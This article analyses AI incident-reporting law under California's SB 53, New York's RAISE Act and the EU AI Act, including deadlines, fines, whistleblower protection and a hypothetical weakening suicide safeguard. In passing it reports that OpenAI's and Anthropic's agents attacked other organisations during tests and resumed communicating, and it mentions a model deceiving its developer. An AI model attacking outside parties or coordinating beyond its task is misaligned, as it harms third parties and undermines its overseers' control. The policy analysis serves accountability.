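This is a good standard. The entry "[Appendix redacted]" in Anthropic's February report probably wouldn't meet it by itself, unless revealing even the appendix's topic would be dangerous. But the law doesn't require developers to have an outsider check their redactions, as METR did for some of Anthropic's reports. Keeping the full text mainly helps an investigator who already has a reason to ask for it.

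Incident reports are confidential. Any member of the public can submit one, but can't use a records request to read those submitted by developers. California's Office of Emergency Services can share reports with other parts of government, and from 2027 it must produce an annual summary without company names. The summary may help legislators, but deployers won't be able to use it to identify which products to avoid.

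SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or that the company has broken the law. It protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. These provisions might therefore have offered little protection to Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although other employment laws could apply.

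### New York's 72-hour rule

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amendments moved the start to 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53's definitions, including the narrow ones for catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents.

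New York's deadline for most incidents is much shorter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that it has. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, describes the same two triggers in the enacted law.

The second trigger addresses the problem in the General Motors case, where the reporting period didn't start until a committee had declared a defect. A New York developer can't gain time by delaying such a decision. California's 15 days start when a developer "discovers" an incident, so a company could argue that it hadn't discovered one until it finished investigating.

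Even a good trigger has no effect if the law doesn't require developers to report the event. OpenAI opened a security incident over its agents' activity by 5 July 2026. If a 72-hour rule had covered that incident, a report would have been due by 8 July, the day the agents resumed communicating and the period of the attack began. But under New York's definition, an outage with no injuries would be reportable only if it was part of a catastrophe that cost more than $1 billion, or if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

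New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. New York also requires large developers to register every two years with details of their owners and contacts. The new office can consider further reporting or publication rules, and could use this power to require notices about weakened safeguards, at least where the weakness affects catastrophic risk.

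### A weakness that has not yet hurt anyone

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer finds that its safeguard for suicidal users fails in 1% of replies early in a conversation and in 5% after 50 turns. The model has been on sale in Europe and the US for months. Nobody has traced any harm to these failures, and the developer isn't planning a new release.

| Duty | Does the discovery trigger it? | Reason |
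|---|---|---|
| Article 13 instructions | No | The rule hasn't started, and a general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk |
| Article 53 information for deployers | Probably | The weakness is a limitation of the model, but the Act doesn't mention safeguards specifically |
| Article 55 incident report | No | There has been no serious incident |
| Code of Practice Model Report | Probably not | The developer must update the report only if the weakness undermines its case about systemic risk |
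| SB 53 and RAISE transparency reports | No | There is no new or substantially modified model, and the danger isn't catastrophic |
| SB 53 and RAISE incident reports | No | There has been no critical safety incident |
| SB 53 and RAISE bans on misleading statements | No | They cover catastrophic risk and the developer's framework |

So the developer probably has to tell European deployers, with no fixed deadline. None of these duties requires it to tell a user, a parent or an American regulator. If it has told customers that its safeguards work equally well in long conversations, it may be breaking ordinary consumer-protection law, and the eight states suing OpenAI base their claims on that law. A developer that never told customers this has less to correct. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, doesn't require this disclosure either, because its annual reports count crisis referrals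 but not the cases where the chatbot should have made a referral and didn't.

Suppose that a user dies by suicide and the developer concludes that the weakness contributed. In the EU, this could be a serious incident, and the developer would have to report it if the model counts as one with systemic risk. California and New York still wouldn't require a report, because one death is far below the 50-person threshold and a chatbot giving a bad answer isn't normally a loss of control. The 24-hour rules wouldn't apply either, because they also cover only critical safety incidents.

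If the weak safeguard is meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, the developer would have a much stronger reason to update its Model Report in the EU. In California and New York, it could not keep claiming that the safeguard was reliable in long conversations, and it would have to summarise its assessment of the risk when it next released a model. But it probably wouldn't have to file an incident report anywhere unless the weakness led to a catastrophe.

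The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires a report when a software flaw is being actively exploited, even if nobody knows how much damage has resulted. An equivalent rule for AI might require a report when people are exploiting a failure condition or when it is already affecting vulnerable users.

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the government earlier access to information, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the company would presumably have to submit its safety evidence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a weak safeguard before anyone files a report. The revised FRONTIER Act would also set up evaluations. None was law in early December 2026.

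### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their agents' attacks, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

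*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the AI Act covered the attacks, which happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development "before they are placed on the market". That exception seems strongest for the unreleased model in one of Anthropic's incidents, and weaker for any model that customers could already use.

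The European Commission's *Recital 115* supports a broader reading, because it describes a duty to report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. A recital explains the purpose of a law but can't override its articles. Stanciuc's account also includes the possible argument that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code of Practice in 2025. If an attack on another company counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had until about 25 July to report the Hugging Face incident, counting from when it made the connection. It told the public on 21 July. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 23–24 July, so its deadline would have fallen on 28 or 29 July. It published its account on 30 July. Either company may have told the AI Office privately in time, but the public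 can't check because such reports are confidential.

The possible fines are much larger in the EU than in the US states. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales, which would be $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A California penalty could easily cost such a company less than the bad publicity from an honest report, so California's law depends heavily on companies wanting to protect their reputations or avoid a lawsuit.

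It's also too early to use the number of reported incidents to judge how well the state laws work, because California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027 and New York's isn't due until 2028. Even then, a low number could mean that few incidents happened, that the definition excluded most of them, or that developers didn't report them.

### Can a government make a company describe its own weaknesses?

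The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. But companies have successfully challenged broader requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content.

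Making the reports confidential may not solve the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a California rule that required companies to assess how their online services might harm children, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. An AI developer could similarly argue that SB 53 compels it to give opinions about speculative catastrophes.

A notice about a failure condition should be easier to defend than a general risk assessment. "This safeguard failed in 5% of test replies after 50 turns" is a factual statement about a product, based on a test others can repeat, while "This model poses a low catastrophic risk" involves much more judgement. SB 53 also lets developers write their own frameworks and summarise their own conclusions, so the state isn't dictating their opinion. Parts of the law might still fail a legal challenge, but legislators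 could reduce that risk by asking for test results and dates instead of opinions.

### The burden on small companies

A start-up may have no compliance department, so reporting to several governments can take engineers away from fixing the problem. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely avoid this by covering only companies that train extremely large models and requiring risk summaries only from those with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to report critical safety incidents, but the financial penalties for breaking these transparency and reporting rules apply only to large developers.

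Different state rules add some work even for large companies, since a developer might have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. But both reports must include the same four facts, and both states can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily send a copy of a short report to a second office.

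The thresholds can exclude widely used products. A small company can build a popular companion chatbot on someone else's model, or on one that anyone can download, without becoming a frontier developer, and its safeguards could be much worse than OpenAI's. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but a chatbot can seriously harm vulnerable people, one at a time, well before its model poses a catastrophic risk. A reasonable rule would require small companies to write one page on known failure conditions and exempt them from the longer reports.

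### Will anyone read the reports?

Important information can get lost in a long document, as the contractor gap did in Anthropic's August risk report, and more compulsory reporting could easily produce more such documents. It could also encourage developers to list every conceivable weakness to avoid being accused of omitting one, which would make it hard for deployers to find the weakness that matters.

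A report can be useful even if few people read it. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report from developers, and one competent official may be enough to start an investigation. Rival developers and journalists can compare public reports with what companies say elsewhere. The ban on misleading statements gives company lawyers a reason to check the text carefully before publication.

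The objection is stronger for users, who can't read the confidential incident reports and won't read most of the public ones. Laws could help by requiring a short notice in the product or its documentation whenever a developer confirms a serious failure condition. At present, a parent could read every document that SB 53 requires a developer to publish and still not learn that a chatbot's protections for suicidal teenagers weaken after 50 messages.
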